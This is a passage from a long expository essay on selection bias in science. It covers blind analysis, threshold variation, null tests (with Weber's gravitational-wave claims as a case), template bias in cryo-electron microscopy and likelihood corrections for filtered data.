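An offset added to the final answer also does not correct a biased rule. If the experimenter with the balance keeps only gains between 0 and 1 gram, her average will be 0.46 grams with no true gain, whether or not she is blinded. Adding the offset to each reading before filtering can reveal the bias. If a colleague secretly adds 2 grams to every reading, the readings she keeps will still average about 0.6 grams, and subtracting the 2 grams will leave an apparent loss of 1.4 grams. A real gain would not change with the offset. Physicists used a similar method to test a 1981 claim that small niobium spheres carried a third of an electron's charge. BenZvi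 reports that when the analysts added a random number to each measured charge and removed it at the end, the result did not confirm the claim.

Another way to hide the result is to insert false signals. A few people add artificial events to the data and keep a list, while the analysts treat every candidate as possibly real. LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, inserted a fake merger into its data stream years before its first real detection. Inserting false signals tests the whole analysis, including the analysts' judgement. If they relax their standards for an exciting candidate, they risk the embarrassment of announcing a fake. They also learn from missing a false event, because their filter would probably miss a similar real one.

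*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues against blinding because it can severely hamper the search for errors in the apparatus and conceal unexpected events in the hidden region. The paper also questions whether the bias that blinding is meant to prevent exists. Published values of some physical quantities have jumped suddenly over the years, but the jumps coincide with better measuring techniques, so they aren't clear evidence of bias.

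Harrison's evidence for bias is that results sometimes agree too well. In one set of measurements from the LEP collider, the sum of the squared deviations, in units of the stated errors, was 0.92, when about 7 would be normal. Agreement this close should happen by chance in about one set in 250. He admits that he may have picked an unusually striking set, so the evidence for widespread bias is modest. But a secret offset has little drawback, because it leaves all the data open to inspection. The objection is stronger against hidden boxes, which keep some of the data out of view.

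### Applying the rule once

In 1984 the Crystal Ball collaboration announced a new particle with nearly nine times the mass of a proton. The evidence was a peak in photon energies that appeared after a long list of cuts, including some that the group itself called tuning. The group had chosen the cuts while looking at the data. Harrison reports that the peak disappeared when the group removed just one cut, on the angle between the photon and other particles. The collaboration later did a blind analysis of a second batch of data and found no particle.

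A test on new data is fully informative only if the researchers accept its result. *Reproducibility and Replication* says an analysis is fully blind only if they agree beforehand not to change any step after they reveal the result. But sometimes the revealed result is plainly wrong. BenZvi says this happened repeatedly in early searches with IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, when analysts found far too many events because they had forgotten a source of background. He recommends fixing the mistake and publishing the corrected result, with a clear statement that the correction was made after the result was revealed. UBC likewise says that blinding doesn't forbid correcting mistakes. This is compatible with the stricter definition of a blind analysis, because a corrected analysis may well be right even though it is no longer blind. A written plan for what to do if something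 goes wrong makes the correction easier to trust.

### Varying the threshold

Once the main result is fixed, researchers can change the threshold to see how much the result depends on it. Franklin took part in a 1967 experiment that looked for a rare kaon decay into a positron and a neutrino. The group rejected particles that passed through too much material before stopping, because muons from a common decay usually travelled further than positrons. Moving this limit from 45 grams per square centimetre to 40 or 50 did not change the result.

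The group also varied a second cut. A muon that decayed in flight usually sent its positron off at an angle, so they compared where each particle entered the last detector with where its earlier track pointed. This cut reduced the number of candidates from 33 to 13. Widening the accepted area by 2 centimetres left 13, and narrowing it by the same amount left 11. The number of particles in the neighbouring muon region changed much more, rising from 28 to 35 with the wider area and falling to 20 with the narrower one. The group also calculated the final share of rare decays in two ways. Comparing them with another decay that had passed the same cuts gave 2.0 in 100,000, and comparing them with all recorded decays gave 2.2. With so few events, these checks could reveal only a large bias, which was the main worry.

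Results at different thresholds share most of their data, so they should agree more closely than their separate errors suggest. Suppose a prediction-only filter keeps n₁ observations, and a stricter version keeps n₂ of these. If both samples have the same true average, the measured averages should typically differ by

σ × √(1/n₂ − 1/n₁)

For 100 and 80 observations, this is 0.05σ. A difference of 0.15σ is therefore three times what chance would typically produce, although it looks unremarkable beside standard errors of about 0.1σ.

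Reporting only one version of an analysis can reverse its conclusion. In 1985 the physicist Simpson claimed to have found a heavy neutrino, which should leave a kink in the energy spectrum of electrons from radioactive decay. Ohi and colleagues looked for the kink and found none. Simpson then reanalysed their data, using only energies within about 4 keV of where he expected the kink, and found it. He chose this narrow range because almost half of the predicted effect lay within 2 keV of that point. But Douglas Morrison showed that Simpson's line fitted a small fluctuation and missed neighbouring points by many standard deviations. Several later groups analysed both a narrow and a wide range and found no heavy neutrino in either.

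A result that changes with the threshold can still be real. For example, the J/ψ particle appears in electron-positron collisions only when the beams have almost exactly the right energy. Researchers should therefore report every threshold they tried and any physical reason to expect the result to change between them.

### What varying the threshold cannot reveal

An experimenter cannot detect a bias by varying the threshold if the bias is present at every threshold. If she weighs her samples while they are still hot, for example, rising air lifts the pan and lowers every reading, so selecting among the readings cannot correct the error. An agreement filter can even look more reliable as she tightens it, because the average moves toward the prediction whatever the true value is.

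Millikan's largest error was of this kind. His value of 4.774 ± 0.009 is lower than the modern one of 4.803 by more than three times the stated error. Franklin attributes most of the difference to the figure Millikan used for the viscosity of air, which entered the calculation for every drop. He regards repetition by other physicists as the safeguard against Millikan's selectivity. But Richard Feynman, quoted by BenZvi, said that later measurements rose only gradually because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their value was far above Millikan's. Feynman gave no figures, but if he was right, the repetitions were not independent of Millikan's result.

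The A2 meson, a short-lived particle discovered in 1964, shows how far a shared bias can go. Such a particle appears as a peak in a plot of events against mass. In 1965 a group at CERN noticed a dip in the middle of the A2 peak, as if there were two particles of nearly equal mass. The dip reached six standard deviations in new data in 1967 and about five in 1968. Schubelin, who had worked on the CERN experiments, wrote in *The puzzle of the A2 meson* in 1970 that the splitting was "all but certain". When a group at Berkeley saw no dip, he pointed out that a split is much easier to miss than to see, because many faults blur the measured mass. This was true, but it gave physicists a ready reason to distrust any data without a dip.

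Blurring also limits how deep a real dip can look. Lynch (1971), in *A2 Duplicity*, used this limit to compare nine experiments. He fitted each one with a mixture of a single peak and a dipole, which is a double peak that falls to zero in the middle before blurring, and called the dipole's share of the mixture the duplicity, δ. Since δ is 0 for a single peak and 1 for a full dipole, a value above 1 means the dip is deeper than the experiment's resolution allows.

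Five of the nine experiments had a δ above 1, but none was far enough above it to rule out chance. Even the highest value, 1.7, had an error of 0.6. The disagreement between experiments was more informative, since six had values between 0.78 and 1.7, while the other three had values between 0.01 and 0.17, with errors of about 0.14. Lynch also simulated 13 experiments with a single peak, modelled on one of the smaller real experiments. The dipole fitted nine of them better than a single peak did, because the fit could move the dipole to wherever noise had left a gap.

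The same check works on the balance. The gains the experimenter kept had a standard deviation of only 0.6 grams, although the random error of a single weighing was 1 gram. Data that vary less than the instrument's random error have probably been filtered.

Two experiments in early 1971 found no split. According to Physics Today's *Is the A2 meson split?* (1971), the leader of one of them put the chance that its data fitted a dipole at less than one in a million. A few months later, Physics Today's *Latest work on the A2 meson sees no split* (1971) covered an experiment designed to duplicate the original one. Diebold's 1972 conference review, *Meson Resonances*, concluded that the A2 was very likely an ordinary particle and noted that a reanalysis of the old CERN data had found the dip less significant than the group originally believed.

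Harrison says the CERN group's spokesman revealed at the Washington meeting that the group had discarded whole runs in which the split did not appear, citing "running conditions". Harrison, writing in 2002, cites no record of the session. In BenZvi's similar account, the group looked for faults in the instrument only when the split was missing, and found one every time. Neither says how many runs the group discarded.

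Suppose there is no split, each run measures the depth of the dip with the same random error, and the group keeps only runs in which the depth is positive. The experimenter used the same rule on her balance, so the average depth in the kept runs is 0.8 times the error of one run. The dip reaches six standard deviations with 57 kept runs, and the group would need only about 114 runs in total to get that many. A list of the discarded runs, with the reason for discarding each, would expose the bias. Changing the other cuts afterwards would not, because every version of the analysis would use the same 57 runs.

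## How to test the filter on data without a signal

The experimenter with the balance can check what her filter does to noise without a formula. She can weigh some unheated samples twice, record each difference as if heating had caused it, and discard the losses as before. The remaining gains will average about 0.8 grams. Her heated samples gave the same average, so they are no evidence that heating adds mass.

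The unheated samples are null data, meaning data known to contain no signal. Simulated noise can also serve as null data, but a simulation leaves out any fault the researcher doesn't know about, while readings from the real instrument include it. The full test has four steps:

1. Build null data that keep the instrument's noise. With one instrument, record data when the signal is absent, or search for something that can't be there. With two, shift one record in time against the other, which destroys real coincidences but leaves each instrument's noise as it was.
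2. Run the whole analysis on the null data with the same code and the same choices of threshold, as when simulating a filter.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the null data do as well as the real data. If none of 99 null runs matches the real result, she can claim a false alarm rate of about 1%, but not a lower one.
4. Insert signals of known size and count how many the filter recovers. Without this step, a filter that rejects everything would pass the test. On the balance, adding a half-gram weight to unheated samples raises the share of readings that pass from 50% to 69%.

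### Weber's gravitational waves

Joseph Weber's detectors were aluminium bars that should vibrate very slightly when a gravitational wave passes. Heat makes the bars vibrate too, so Weber counted only pulses above a threshold and looked for pulses that reached two bars a thousand miles apart at the same moment. In 1969 he claimed to detect about seven gravitational pulses a day. According to Franklin, this was more than a thousand times the rate physicists expected from cosmic events.

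Weber's group made null data from its own records by delaying one of them by up to 90 seconds and counting the coincidences again. A wave can't cause pulses 30 seconds apart, so the counts at long delays showed how many coincidences chance produced. In 20.8 days of data published in 1973, chance accounted for 414 coincidences, and the group attributed the excess at zero delay to gravitational waves. But this comparison is fair only if nobody uses the count at zero delay to choose the thresholds. Tony Tyson, who worked on a rival experiment, told a 1974 conference in Tel Aviv that Weber or his programmer adjusted the analysis almost continuously to maximise that count.

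James Levine tested the effect of such adjustments on random data, and his IBM colleague Richard Garwin published the result in a 1974 letter to Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. Levine generated two streams of random numbers to represent two antennas and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried three thresholds on each antenna, nine combinations in all, and kept the combination with the largest excess of coincidences at zero delay. The total expected by chance was 1,811 coincidences. The selected segments had 258 more, an excess of about six standard deviations (one standard deviation was 42), although the data contained only noise.

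The chance count was about 45 coincidences per segment, with a standard deviation of 6.7. Picking the best combination added about 6.5 per segment on average, slightly less than one standard deviation. Over 40 segments, the added coincidences grow by a factor of 40, but the random scatter grows only by the square root of 40, or about 6.3. With 160 segments, the same rule would give an excess of about 12 standard deviations, so collecting more data makes the false signal look more certain.

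Garwin presented this as an extreme example, and it doesn't prove that Weber's group selected data in the same way. Weber denied that they had. At Tel Aviv he said that nobody had changed the parameters for almost a year and that the computer routinely printed results for 31 thresholds. He added that the excess was above three standard deviations over a wide range of thresholds, and that he hadn't picked the most attractive one. Franklin points out that Weber never said whether all the results in a given plot came from the same threshold. Choosing a threshold separately for every segment could explain the whole excess, while choosing the best of the 31 once for the whole record would add at most about two standard deviations on average, which is too little to explain it.

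Peter Kafka, another critic, had found a similar peak in his own data, 3.6 standard deviations high at zero delay. Weber cited it as support, but Kafka disagreed because the peak came from only 16 days out of 150. He had divided the data into 13 pieces and tried at least seven pairs of thresholds. A fluctuation of that size has a probability of about 1 in 6,000, but 91 attempts (13 × 7) raise the chance of seeing one to about 1.4%, if the attempts are independent. Kafka himself estimated the chance to be on the order of 1%.

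Weber's group also ran a null test by accident. Weber had reported a 2.6-standard-deviation excess of coincident pulses between a bar in Maryland and David Douglass's bar at the University of Rochester. The excess appeared at a delay of 1.2 seconds, which matched a known offset between the clocks. But one laboratory kept its records in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so the pulses counted as simultaneous were four hours apart. Chance would produce such an excess at a given delay about once in 200 tries. Weber replied in the same issue of Physics Today that he had never claimed a positive result from these unpublished data, and that the excess was larger after corrections.

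Douglass also found a programming error. When a pulse fell in the first or last tenth of a second of a record, the program counted it as coincident with the next pulse from the other antenna, however much later it came. This error had created nearly all the coincidences on a four-day tape. Running random data through the same program would have revealed the problem, which is a good reason to test the actual code rather than a simplified version. Weber's group corrected the error within a week, but Weber maintained that the tape still showed eight events a day and that his conclusions had never depended on one series of tapes.

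### Testing with inserted signals

Weber's critics also inserted signals by sending pulses of acoustic energy into their bars. They analysed the output with two algorithms. The linear one used both the amplitude and the phase of the vibration, while the non-linear one, which Weber preferred, used only the amplitude. Tyson's inserted pulses produced a clear peak with the linear algorithm and none with the non-linear one. He offset the pulses by two seconds so that they couldn't hide a real signal at zero delay.

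Franklin reports that Weber accepted that the linear algorithm was 20 times more efficient at finding these pulses. Weber still preferred his own because it gave a more significant excess in his data, so he was choosing his method by its result. He argued that real waves might last longer than the inserted pulses, and that his algorithm might detect long pulses better.

This is a reasonable objection, because a test with inserted signals measures recovery only for signals like the ones inserted. The critics answered it by applying Weber's algorithm to their own data, and they found no excess. Another experimenter, Drever, tested his apparatus with pulses of various shapes and lengths. It was less sensitive to long pulses, but he searched for them specifically and found none. He thought every experiment had some loophole, but that other experiments closed most of these loopholes.

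The size of the inserted signals matters too. *Absence of gravity wave signals in a bar at 1695 Hz* (1973) describes a 118-kilogram bar that received test impulses with an energy of 600 kelvin, about twice the typical thermal energy at room temperature. The threshold was 537 kelvin, and 60% of the test impulses passed it. In nine days of observation, at most one impulse passed the threshold. Seven impulses a day of the same size as the test impulses would have produced about 38 detections. But Weber objected that this bar had only a tenth of the mass of his smallest detector and was among the least sensitive in operation. If the waves he claimed gave the bar much less than 600 kelvin, the 60% detection rate doesn't apply to them.

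Inserted signals can also show what a real signal should look like after the analysis. Levine simulated pulses passing through electronics like Weber's, which responded too slowly to time the pulses to within a tenth of a second. The simulated coincidences spread over several neighbouring delays, whereas Weber's excess fell within a single tenth-of-a-second interval. Garwin concluded that gravitational waves could not have produced Weber's excess. Weber said he had answered this point in the Tel Aviv proceedings. By then six other experiments had found no waves, and most physicists had stopped believing Weber's claim to have detected them.

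### How selected noise turns into the template

Balanov and colleagues applied the same kind of test to electron microscopy. Their experiment, which produced ribosome structures from noise, used template matching. The researcher first scales each template so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. The program then multiplies a patch of the image by each template, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products to get a score for that template. It keeps the patch if the highest score reaches the threshold T, but doesn't record which template matched.

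They proved what happens if the images contain only noise. With a single template, any patch is the sum of two parts, a multiple of the template and a remainder that has no correlation with it. The filter uses only the first part. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the remainder is as likely to be positive as negative at every point, so it averages to zero. The first part is a single number that had to exceed T, exactly like a reading on the balance, so its average is σλ(T/σ). The average patch therefore converges to

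σλ(T/σ) × template

This holds for any threshold T, and the multiplier is never smaller than T. The multiplier is 4.04 for σ = 1 and the threshold of 3.8 used in the ribosome experiment.

This bias is not visible in a single patch. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels has 2,304 independent errors, which together are about 12 times as strong as the template part, so the patch correlates with the template at only about 0.08. Averaging 10,000 patches makes the rest of the error 100 times weaker but leaves the template part unchanged, which raises the correlation to about 0.99. Smaller images need fewer patches to reach the same correlation, so small molecules are more vulnerable to this bias.

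With several templates, software has to work out which patches belong together. Balanov and colleagues proved that the group averages still converge to the templates, apart from their scale, as the number of patches and the threshold grow. In one test they used portraits of ten physicists as templates and pure noise as data. The group averages did not match the portraits at low thresholds, but they came closer as the threshold rose. Researchers often raise the threshold to exclude noise, but the noise that still passes then resembles the template more closely. The method also works in three dimensions, where 20,000 pieces selected from a volume of noise produced a structure with a correlation of 0.9 with the enzyme used as the template.

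Real microscope noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so the average converges to an altered version of the template, typically a blurred one. Averaging null data made of independent random pixels would therefore still reveal an artefact, but not the same one that real noise produces.

A micrograph normally contains some real molecules, so the researchers also tested a mixture. They placed 200 images of the enzyme beta-galactosidase in each simulated micrograph, with a noise variance 25 times that of the signal. At a threshold of 4, the program picked about 350 patches per micrograph, so at least 150 were not real molecules. The reconstruction had a correlation of 0.51 with the true structure when the templates showed the correct enzyme, but only 0.33 when they showed a ribosome. With the ribosome templates, some group averages showed the enzyme, others showed the ribosome, and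 the three-dimensional structure had features of both. Such a structure may be harder to recognise as wrong than a complete fabrication, because part of it is correct.

### The difference from "Einstein from noise"

Structural biologists often associate this bias with an older effect called "Einstein from noise". In this thought experiment, a researcher has images of pure noise but believes that each contains a portrait of Einstein in an unknown position. She shifts each image to where it best matches the portrait, and averaging the shifted images produces a recognisable Einstein. The effect was central to a controversy over the structure of an HIV molecule.

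The bias in this average comes from alignment, because the researcher chooses the position where each image best matches the portrait. It can't come from discarding images, since the average includes all of them. The average resembles the portrait but generally doesn't reproduce it exactly, whereas the average of selected patches converges to the template itself, apart from its scale.

The two effects also need different remedies. Starting the alignment from a random image instead of a template helps to prevent Einstein from appearing, but not if the images were already selected with a template. In the experiments with ribosomes and enzymes, the software that sorted and averaged the patches started at random and still recovered the templates.

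### Why two halves of the data can agree on nothing

A standard check in this field is to divide the images into two halves, reconstruct the molecule separately from each, and compare the results. Biologists measure the agreement at each level of detail with the Fourier shell correlation. They usually trust the structure down to the level of detail where the correlation falls to 0.143.

Balanov and colleagues tried this check on pure noise. They split the micrographs into two halves, picked 100,000 patches from each, and made two independent reconstructions. The correlation between the reconstructions was close to zero, as it should be, when they chose patches at random. It was high with template matching, and less high with Topaz, a neural network trained to find molecules. Topaz uses no explicit template, but its training biases it toward patches that look like molecules, and the average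 of the patches it picked from noise showed a faint disc.

The check fails because the two halves have different noise but the same bias. In the 48-by-48 example, the average of each half is 4.04 times the template plus leftover noise. The correlation between the two averages is about 0.4 with 100 patches in each half and about 0.99 with 10,000. If the experimenter with the balance splits her kept gains into two groups, both groups will average 0.8 grams. Agreement between halves measures how much random noise is left, and a filter applied to both halves can produce that agreement without any signal. The EPOS II group's split did expose a false peak, but only because the group had tuned its cuts to the fluctuations in one half.

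Using unrelated templates for the two halves would make the comparison more informative, because noise would then produce a different structure in each half, while real molecules would still contribute the same structure to both.

### Leaving out part of the template

Another way to test a template is to check the result for something the template didn't contain. *Locating macromolecular assemblies in cells by 2D template matching with cisTEM* describes the usual method, which is to blur the template until it shows only the molecule's overall shape. If the reconstruction then contains fine details, such as the side chains of a protein, they can't have come from the template. But some searches need the fine details to find a molecule among the others in a cell, so researchers can instead leave one part of the molecule out of the template and keep the rest sharp.

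Lucas, Himes and Grigorieff (2023), in *Baited reconstruction with 2D template matching for high-resolution structure determination*, called this approach baited reconstruction because the known part of the molecule serves as bait for the unknown part. It can work because, by the theorem about selected noise, noise that doesn't contribute to the template score averages to zero. If the omitted part appears in the result, it therefore probably comes from real molecules. This argument could be weaker if noise in the omitted part is correlated with noise around it, since some of the template would then appear in the omitted region.

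Their search used a very strict threshold of 7.3 standard deviations. The program compared each image with the template at about 7 trillion combinations of position and orientation. Normally distributed noise exceeds 7.3 standard deviations about once in that many tries, so the threshold should allow one false detection per image. They searched 558 images of beta-galactosidase with a molecule bound to it, using a template from which they had removed everything within 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) of the binding site. The final reconstruction, from 55,627 detections above a stricter threshold of 9, showed the bound molecule and even individual water molecules in the region removed from the template.

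They also ran a null test by searching for GroEL, a protein of similar size that wasn't in the sample. In the first 277 images, excluding two damaged ones, they got 53 detections above the default threshold. This was fewer than the one per image they had allowed for, and no detection scored above 9.

Testing is harder with images of cells because other molecules overlap with the target. In 37 images of yeast, Lucas and colleagues found 12,210 copies of the large part of the ribosome. When they left one protein out of the template, that protein still appeared in the reconstruction as clearly as its surroundings. They then left out every 20th building block of the ribosome's proteins and RNA, about 3% of its mass. They lost fewer than 1% of the detections, and the missing pieces reappeared in the reconstruction.

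The scattered gaps also let them measure the bias. They made one reconstruction with the full template and one with the incomplete template, and compared the density ρ of the omitted regions in the two:

Ω = (ρ_full − ρ_omit) / ρ_full

If the regions are equally dense in both, Ω is 0% and the template added nothing. If they appear only when the template contains them, Ω is 100%. Ω approached 100% at low thresholds, where most detections were noise. It fell as the threshold rose, but levelled off at about 8%. In pure noise, raising the threshold has the opposite effect and makes the result more like the template. When real molecules are present, a higher threshold also removes false detections, and in these data that effect was much larger.

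The remaining 8% probably comes from alignment. Even with a real molecule, noise can shift the best match slightly towards whatever the template contains. Lucas and colleagues also found more false detections at low thresholds than their formula predicted. The formula assumes uniform normal noise, but the background in a cell varies from place to place. When they instead estimated the number of false detections from the data, Ω was roughly proportional to the share of detections that were false.

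### What the reviewers disputed

In the reviewers' comments, published with the paper, one reviewer asked why the whole reconstruction can't be trusted once the omitted parts have appeared, since every part depends on the same detections and alignments. Lucas and colleagues agreed that this was a reasonable assumption but said it wasn't proof. If the template differs from the real molecule in one region, the bias may be larger there than in the region they tested. The reviewer also suggested the reverse experiment of adding a feature that doesn't exist and seeing whether it appears in the result. Lucas and colleagues left the different sources of bias to a later study.

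Another reviewer thought the leftover 8% was probably "some sort of problem", particularly because the predicted number of false detections had been wrong. The authors added some discussion and said a full explanation needed more work.

A reviewer raised a stronger objection, that the choice of ribosomes seemed "cherry-picked" because they are large and give an unusually strong signal. For a smaller protein, the same threshold would still exclude noise, but it would also reject most of the real molecules. Lucas and colleagues responded by analysing how detection depends on mass. In 150-nanometre-thick slices of cells, the detection limit is about 300 kilodaltons, several times the mass of a typical protein. The same reviewer worried that people who didn't understand the threshold would use the method carelessly and treat their templates as "unoverfittable".

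This worry seems justified, since the good results depended on a threshold that excluded nearly all the noise. In later work from Grigorieff's laboratory, *Structure Determination in Cell Slices using 2D Template Matching* (2025), Elferich, Diggs and colleagues also warn that template bias can dominate a reconstruction, and recommend removing the regions of interest from the template.

Removing one region from the template gives an unbiased view of that region only. To check the entire molecule, researchers would have to leave out each part in turn and combine the results, which Lucas and colleagues describe as a possible gold standard but too computationally demanding in most cases. They give 45 hours on a graphics processor as the time to search one image with one template. At that rate, searching the 37 yeast images with 20 templates, each missing a different twentieth of the ribosome,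 would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years on one processor.

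## How to correct the estimate for what was discarded

A researcher who knows exactly how a filter works can often correct the result afterwards. The precision of the corrected estimate depends mainly on what she still knows about the data she rejected. Suppose the experimenter with the balance measures 1,497 heated samples, each with a true gain of half a gram, and keeps only readings above 2 grams. Each reading still has an error of 1 gram. About 100 readings pass, averaging 2.44 grams. She can correct this average using only the readings she kept, or also use information about the other 1,397.

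### Survivors only

The correction uses a likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data for each possible value of the true signal s. The best estimate is the value of s that makes the data most probable. Without a filter, a reading y contributes the height at y of a normal curve centred on s. A survivor can only lie above the threshold T, so she cuts off the part of the curve below T and scales up the rest until its area is 1 again. This gives the truncated likelihood

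L(s) = ∏ φ((y − s)/σ) / [σ × (1 − Φ((T − s)/σ))]

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the survivors. It is largest when the average that the bias formula predicts, s + σλ(a), equals the average she observed. She is running the bias formula backwards, and an average of 2.44 grams gives a true gain of 0.5.

This estimate has a standard error of 0.26 grams, so it barely distinguishes a gain of half a gram from none. The survivors' average has a standard error of only 0.039 grams, but when the true gain is near half a gram, that average rises by just 0.15 grams for each gram of true gain. Converting the average into an estimate of the true gain therefore multiplies its error by almost seven. She would have estimated a gain of 0.22 grams if the survivors had averaged 2.40 grams, and 0.76 grams if they had averaged 2.48.

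The average responds so weakly because the surviving readings cluster just above the threshold whatever the true gain is. Half of them lie below 2.33 grams if the gain is 0.5, and below 2.28 grams if there is no gain. The share of readings that pass depends much more on the gain, but the truncated likelihood loses that information when it scales the area to 1. As a result, the 100 surviving readings contain only about as much information about the gain as 15 unfiltered ones.

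### Survivors and the number discarded

If she also knows that m readings failed, she can include the probability of each failure. She doesn't know the values of these readings, only that they were below T, so each contributes the area of the curve below T. The result is the censored likelihood

L(s) = [∏ φ((y − s)/σ) / σ] × Φ((T − s)/σ)ᵐ

With m = 1,397, the standard error falls from 0.26 to 0.049 grams. Almost all of the improvement comes from the count of readings that passed. With no gain, about 34 of the 1,497 readings would pass instead of 100, and chance changes the number by only about 10. She could ignore the survivors' values and estimate the gain from the count alone with a standard error of 0.050 grams.

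The correction requires the total number of readings as well as the number that survived the filter, because 100 survivors could be 6.7% of 1,497 readings or 2.3% of about 4,400. Anyone who filters data should therefore record how many items they tested, even if they have no room to store the items themselves.

In an example from KIPAC, astronomers want to know how the number of red galaxies in a cluster, its richness, depends on the cluster's mass. Their survey finds only clusters above a certain richness. Most low-mass clusters are not rich enough to be detected, so the few that are detected are unusually rich for their mass, and a line fitted to the detected clusters is too high at the low-mass end. Suppose the survey finds three clusters of a certain low mass, all just above the limit. Their exact richness is not very informative, since any low-mass cluster in the survey has to be near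 the limit. The number of detections, three rather than none or 3,000, is more informative, because a line drawn through these clusters would predict many more than three.

Some astronomers have tried to correct for the limit with a truncated normal curve, without using cluster counts. According to KIPAC, the best-fitting line still passes through the lightest detected clusters, when it should run well below them. Using the counts requires knowing fairly well how many clusters of each mass exist. The experimenter has a similar problem if only some of her samples gain mass, because the count then depends on how many samples gain mass as well as on how much they gain.

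### A random sample of the discarded readings

Both likelihoods assume that the errors follow a normal curve. If the discarded readings still exist, she can avoid this assumption by drawing a random sample of them. Suppose she looks up 100 of the 1,397. Each of these then has to stand for about 14 discarded readings, while each survivor stands only for itself. In general, she divides every reading by π, the probability that it entered the analysis:

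estimate = Σ(y/π) / Σ(1/π)

This is called inverse-probability weighting. Here π is 1 for the survivors and 100/1,397, or about 0.07, for the sampled readings. The sampled readings average about 0.36 grams, and the weighted average of both groups is 0.5.

The standard error is 0.083 grams, larger than the 0.049 from the censored likelihood. She would need to look up about 300 discarded readings to match the smaller figure. But the weighted average is correct whatever the shape of the error distribution, as long as the errors average zero. She can also use the sample to test the normal curve, because if the curve fits, the discarded readings should average 0.36.

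Weighting cannot correct an estimate based only on the readings that passed the filter. Those readings are all above 2 grams, so any weighted average of them is too. Weighting works only if every reading had some chance of entering the analysis, and a strict threshold gives the readings below it no chance. A filter that keeps everything above the threshold and a random few per cent of the rest avoids this problem with little downside.

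### A fresh measurement of the survivors

She could also measure each survivor's gain again and average only the new readings. The filter selected favourable errors in the first readings, but it can't affect errors in readings taken afterwards, so the new average is unbiased. Its standard error is 0.10 grams.

The new measurement must share no error with the old one. If the gain is the difference between two equally noisy weighings and she repeats only the second, the new gain still contains the error in the starting weight. Half of the bias remains, and the new gains will average about 1.5 grams.

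Measuring the selected objects again also gives an estimate for those objects only. In the mixed population of 10,000 objects of strength 1 and 100 of strength 3, it would give the selected objects' average true strength, 1.36, but the average for the whole population is 1.02.

### All the data

If she keeps every reading, she needs no correction. The plain average of all 1,497 has a standard error of 0.026 grams.

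| What she uses | Standard error (grams) | Must know the shape of the error distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 survivors | 0.26 | Yes |
| Survivors and the number discarded | 0.049 | Yes |
| Survivors and a random 100 of the discarded readings | 0.083 | No |
| A new measurement of each survivor | 0.10 | No |
| All 1,497 readings | 0.026 | No |

Even the best correction of the filtered data gives an estimate only as precise as about 420 unfiltered readings would, so filtering was equivalent to losing more than two thirds of her data.

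### Dividing by the detectable fraction

Gravitational-wave astronomers have fewer options. They cannot remeasure a merger of two black holes, because it happens only once, and they do not know how many mergers went undetected. Mergers also differ in mass, distance and orientation, so there is no single true value to estimate. Astronomers instead want to know the properties of the population, such as how quickly black holes become rarer with increasing mass.

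Mandel, Farr and Gair (2018), in *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases*, derive the general formula for this problem. Let d be the data recorded for one event, θ its true properties and Λ the numbers that describe the population. The likelihood is

L(Λ) = ∏ [∫ p(d|θ) p(θ|Λ) dθ] / α(Λ)

with

α(Λ) = ∫ p_det(θ) p(θ|Λ) dθ

The numerator is the probability of the event's data, averaged over all the properties the event might have. The selection function p_det is the probability of detecting an event with given true properties. Averaging p_det over the population gives α, the fraction of all mergers that the search would detect. In the balance example, every sample has the same true gain, so α is the share of readings above T, and the formula becomes the truncated likelihood.

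Dividing by α corrects for Malmquist bias. Detectors can pick up heavy black holes from further away because their waves are stronger, so without the correction the analysis would overestimate how common they are. The correction makes little difference when α hardly depends on the quantity of interest, as in Mandel and colleagues' example of early measurements of the Hubble constant from merging neutron stars.

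They say the most common mistake is to multiply the probability of each event by p_det, on the grounds that the event had to be detected. The recorded data already determine whether an event passed the threshold, so for an event in the catalogue, the probability of passing given its data is exactly 1. In the balance example, multiplying by the probability of passing without dividing by α gives an estimated gain of about 2.8 grams, which is worse than the uncorrected 2.44. If both steps are done, the two factors cancel and the estimate is still 2.44. Mandel and colleagues tried the first version on simulated neutron-star mergers. With 10 events, the bias was smaller than the statistical error, but with 100 it was several times as large.

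When the model also predicts N, the total number of mergers during the observations, the number of detections n becomes informative too. The division by α for each event is then replaced by the factor

Nⁿ × e^(−Nα)

which compares n with the expected number of detections, Nα. If nobody has any idea of N, this version leads back to the first one. Mandel and colleagues also simulated a telescope survey that detected 24 objects and missed 80. From the 24, they recovered the distribution of luminosities and the approximate total number of objects. They could do this because they knew the detection limit and the type of curve that the luminosities followed.

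*GWTC-5.0* (2026), an analysis of 267 mergers by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, still follows this approach, using the version with N.

### Measuring the fraction with inserted signals

In a real search, the noise changes from hour to hour and the software applies many criteria, so the collaborations measure α with inserted signals. It would be far too slow to repeat the search for every population that someone might propose. Essick, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns*, explain how one set of simulated signals can serve for all of them. They estimate α as

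α(Λ) ≈ (1/N_inj) × Σ p(θ|Λ) / p(θ|inserted)

where N_inj is the number of simulated signals and the sum covers only those that the search recovered. Each recovered signal gets a weight that says how much more common its type is in the proposed population than among the inserted signals. This is another form of inverse-probability weighting.

For the mixed population, suppose a researcher inserts 1,000 signals of strength 1 and 1,000 of strength 3, and recovers 23 of the weak ones and 500 of the strong ones. If weak and strong objects are equally common, α is 523/2,000, or 26%. If there are 100 weak objects for each strong one, each weak signal gets a weight of 1.98 and each strong signal a weight of 0.02, and α is 2.8%. The second estimate is much less precise because it depends mostly on the 23 weak signals. Its 523 recovered signals give only about as much precision as 34 equally weighted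 ones would.

Essick and colleagues had to allow for this loss when they planned their campaign. A stable analysis needs an effective number of recovered signals at least four times the number of real events. They expected up to 612 events, so they needed an effective number of at least about 2,450, and they considered 10,000 safer. With a complicated population model, the effective number can be as low as 1% of the signals recovered, so they aimed to recover a million. For the first part of the latest observing run (May 2023 to January 2024), they generated 433 million simulated signals and added nearly 4 million of these to the data. The search recovered 476,415. For observations since 2019, *GWTC-5.0* uses about 1.21 million recovered signals.

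Essick and colleagues also found that the number of recovered signals varied by about 20% over the day, peaking in the middle of the North American night. They attribute this to human activity near the detectors. Maintenance on Tuesdays added a weekly cycle.

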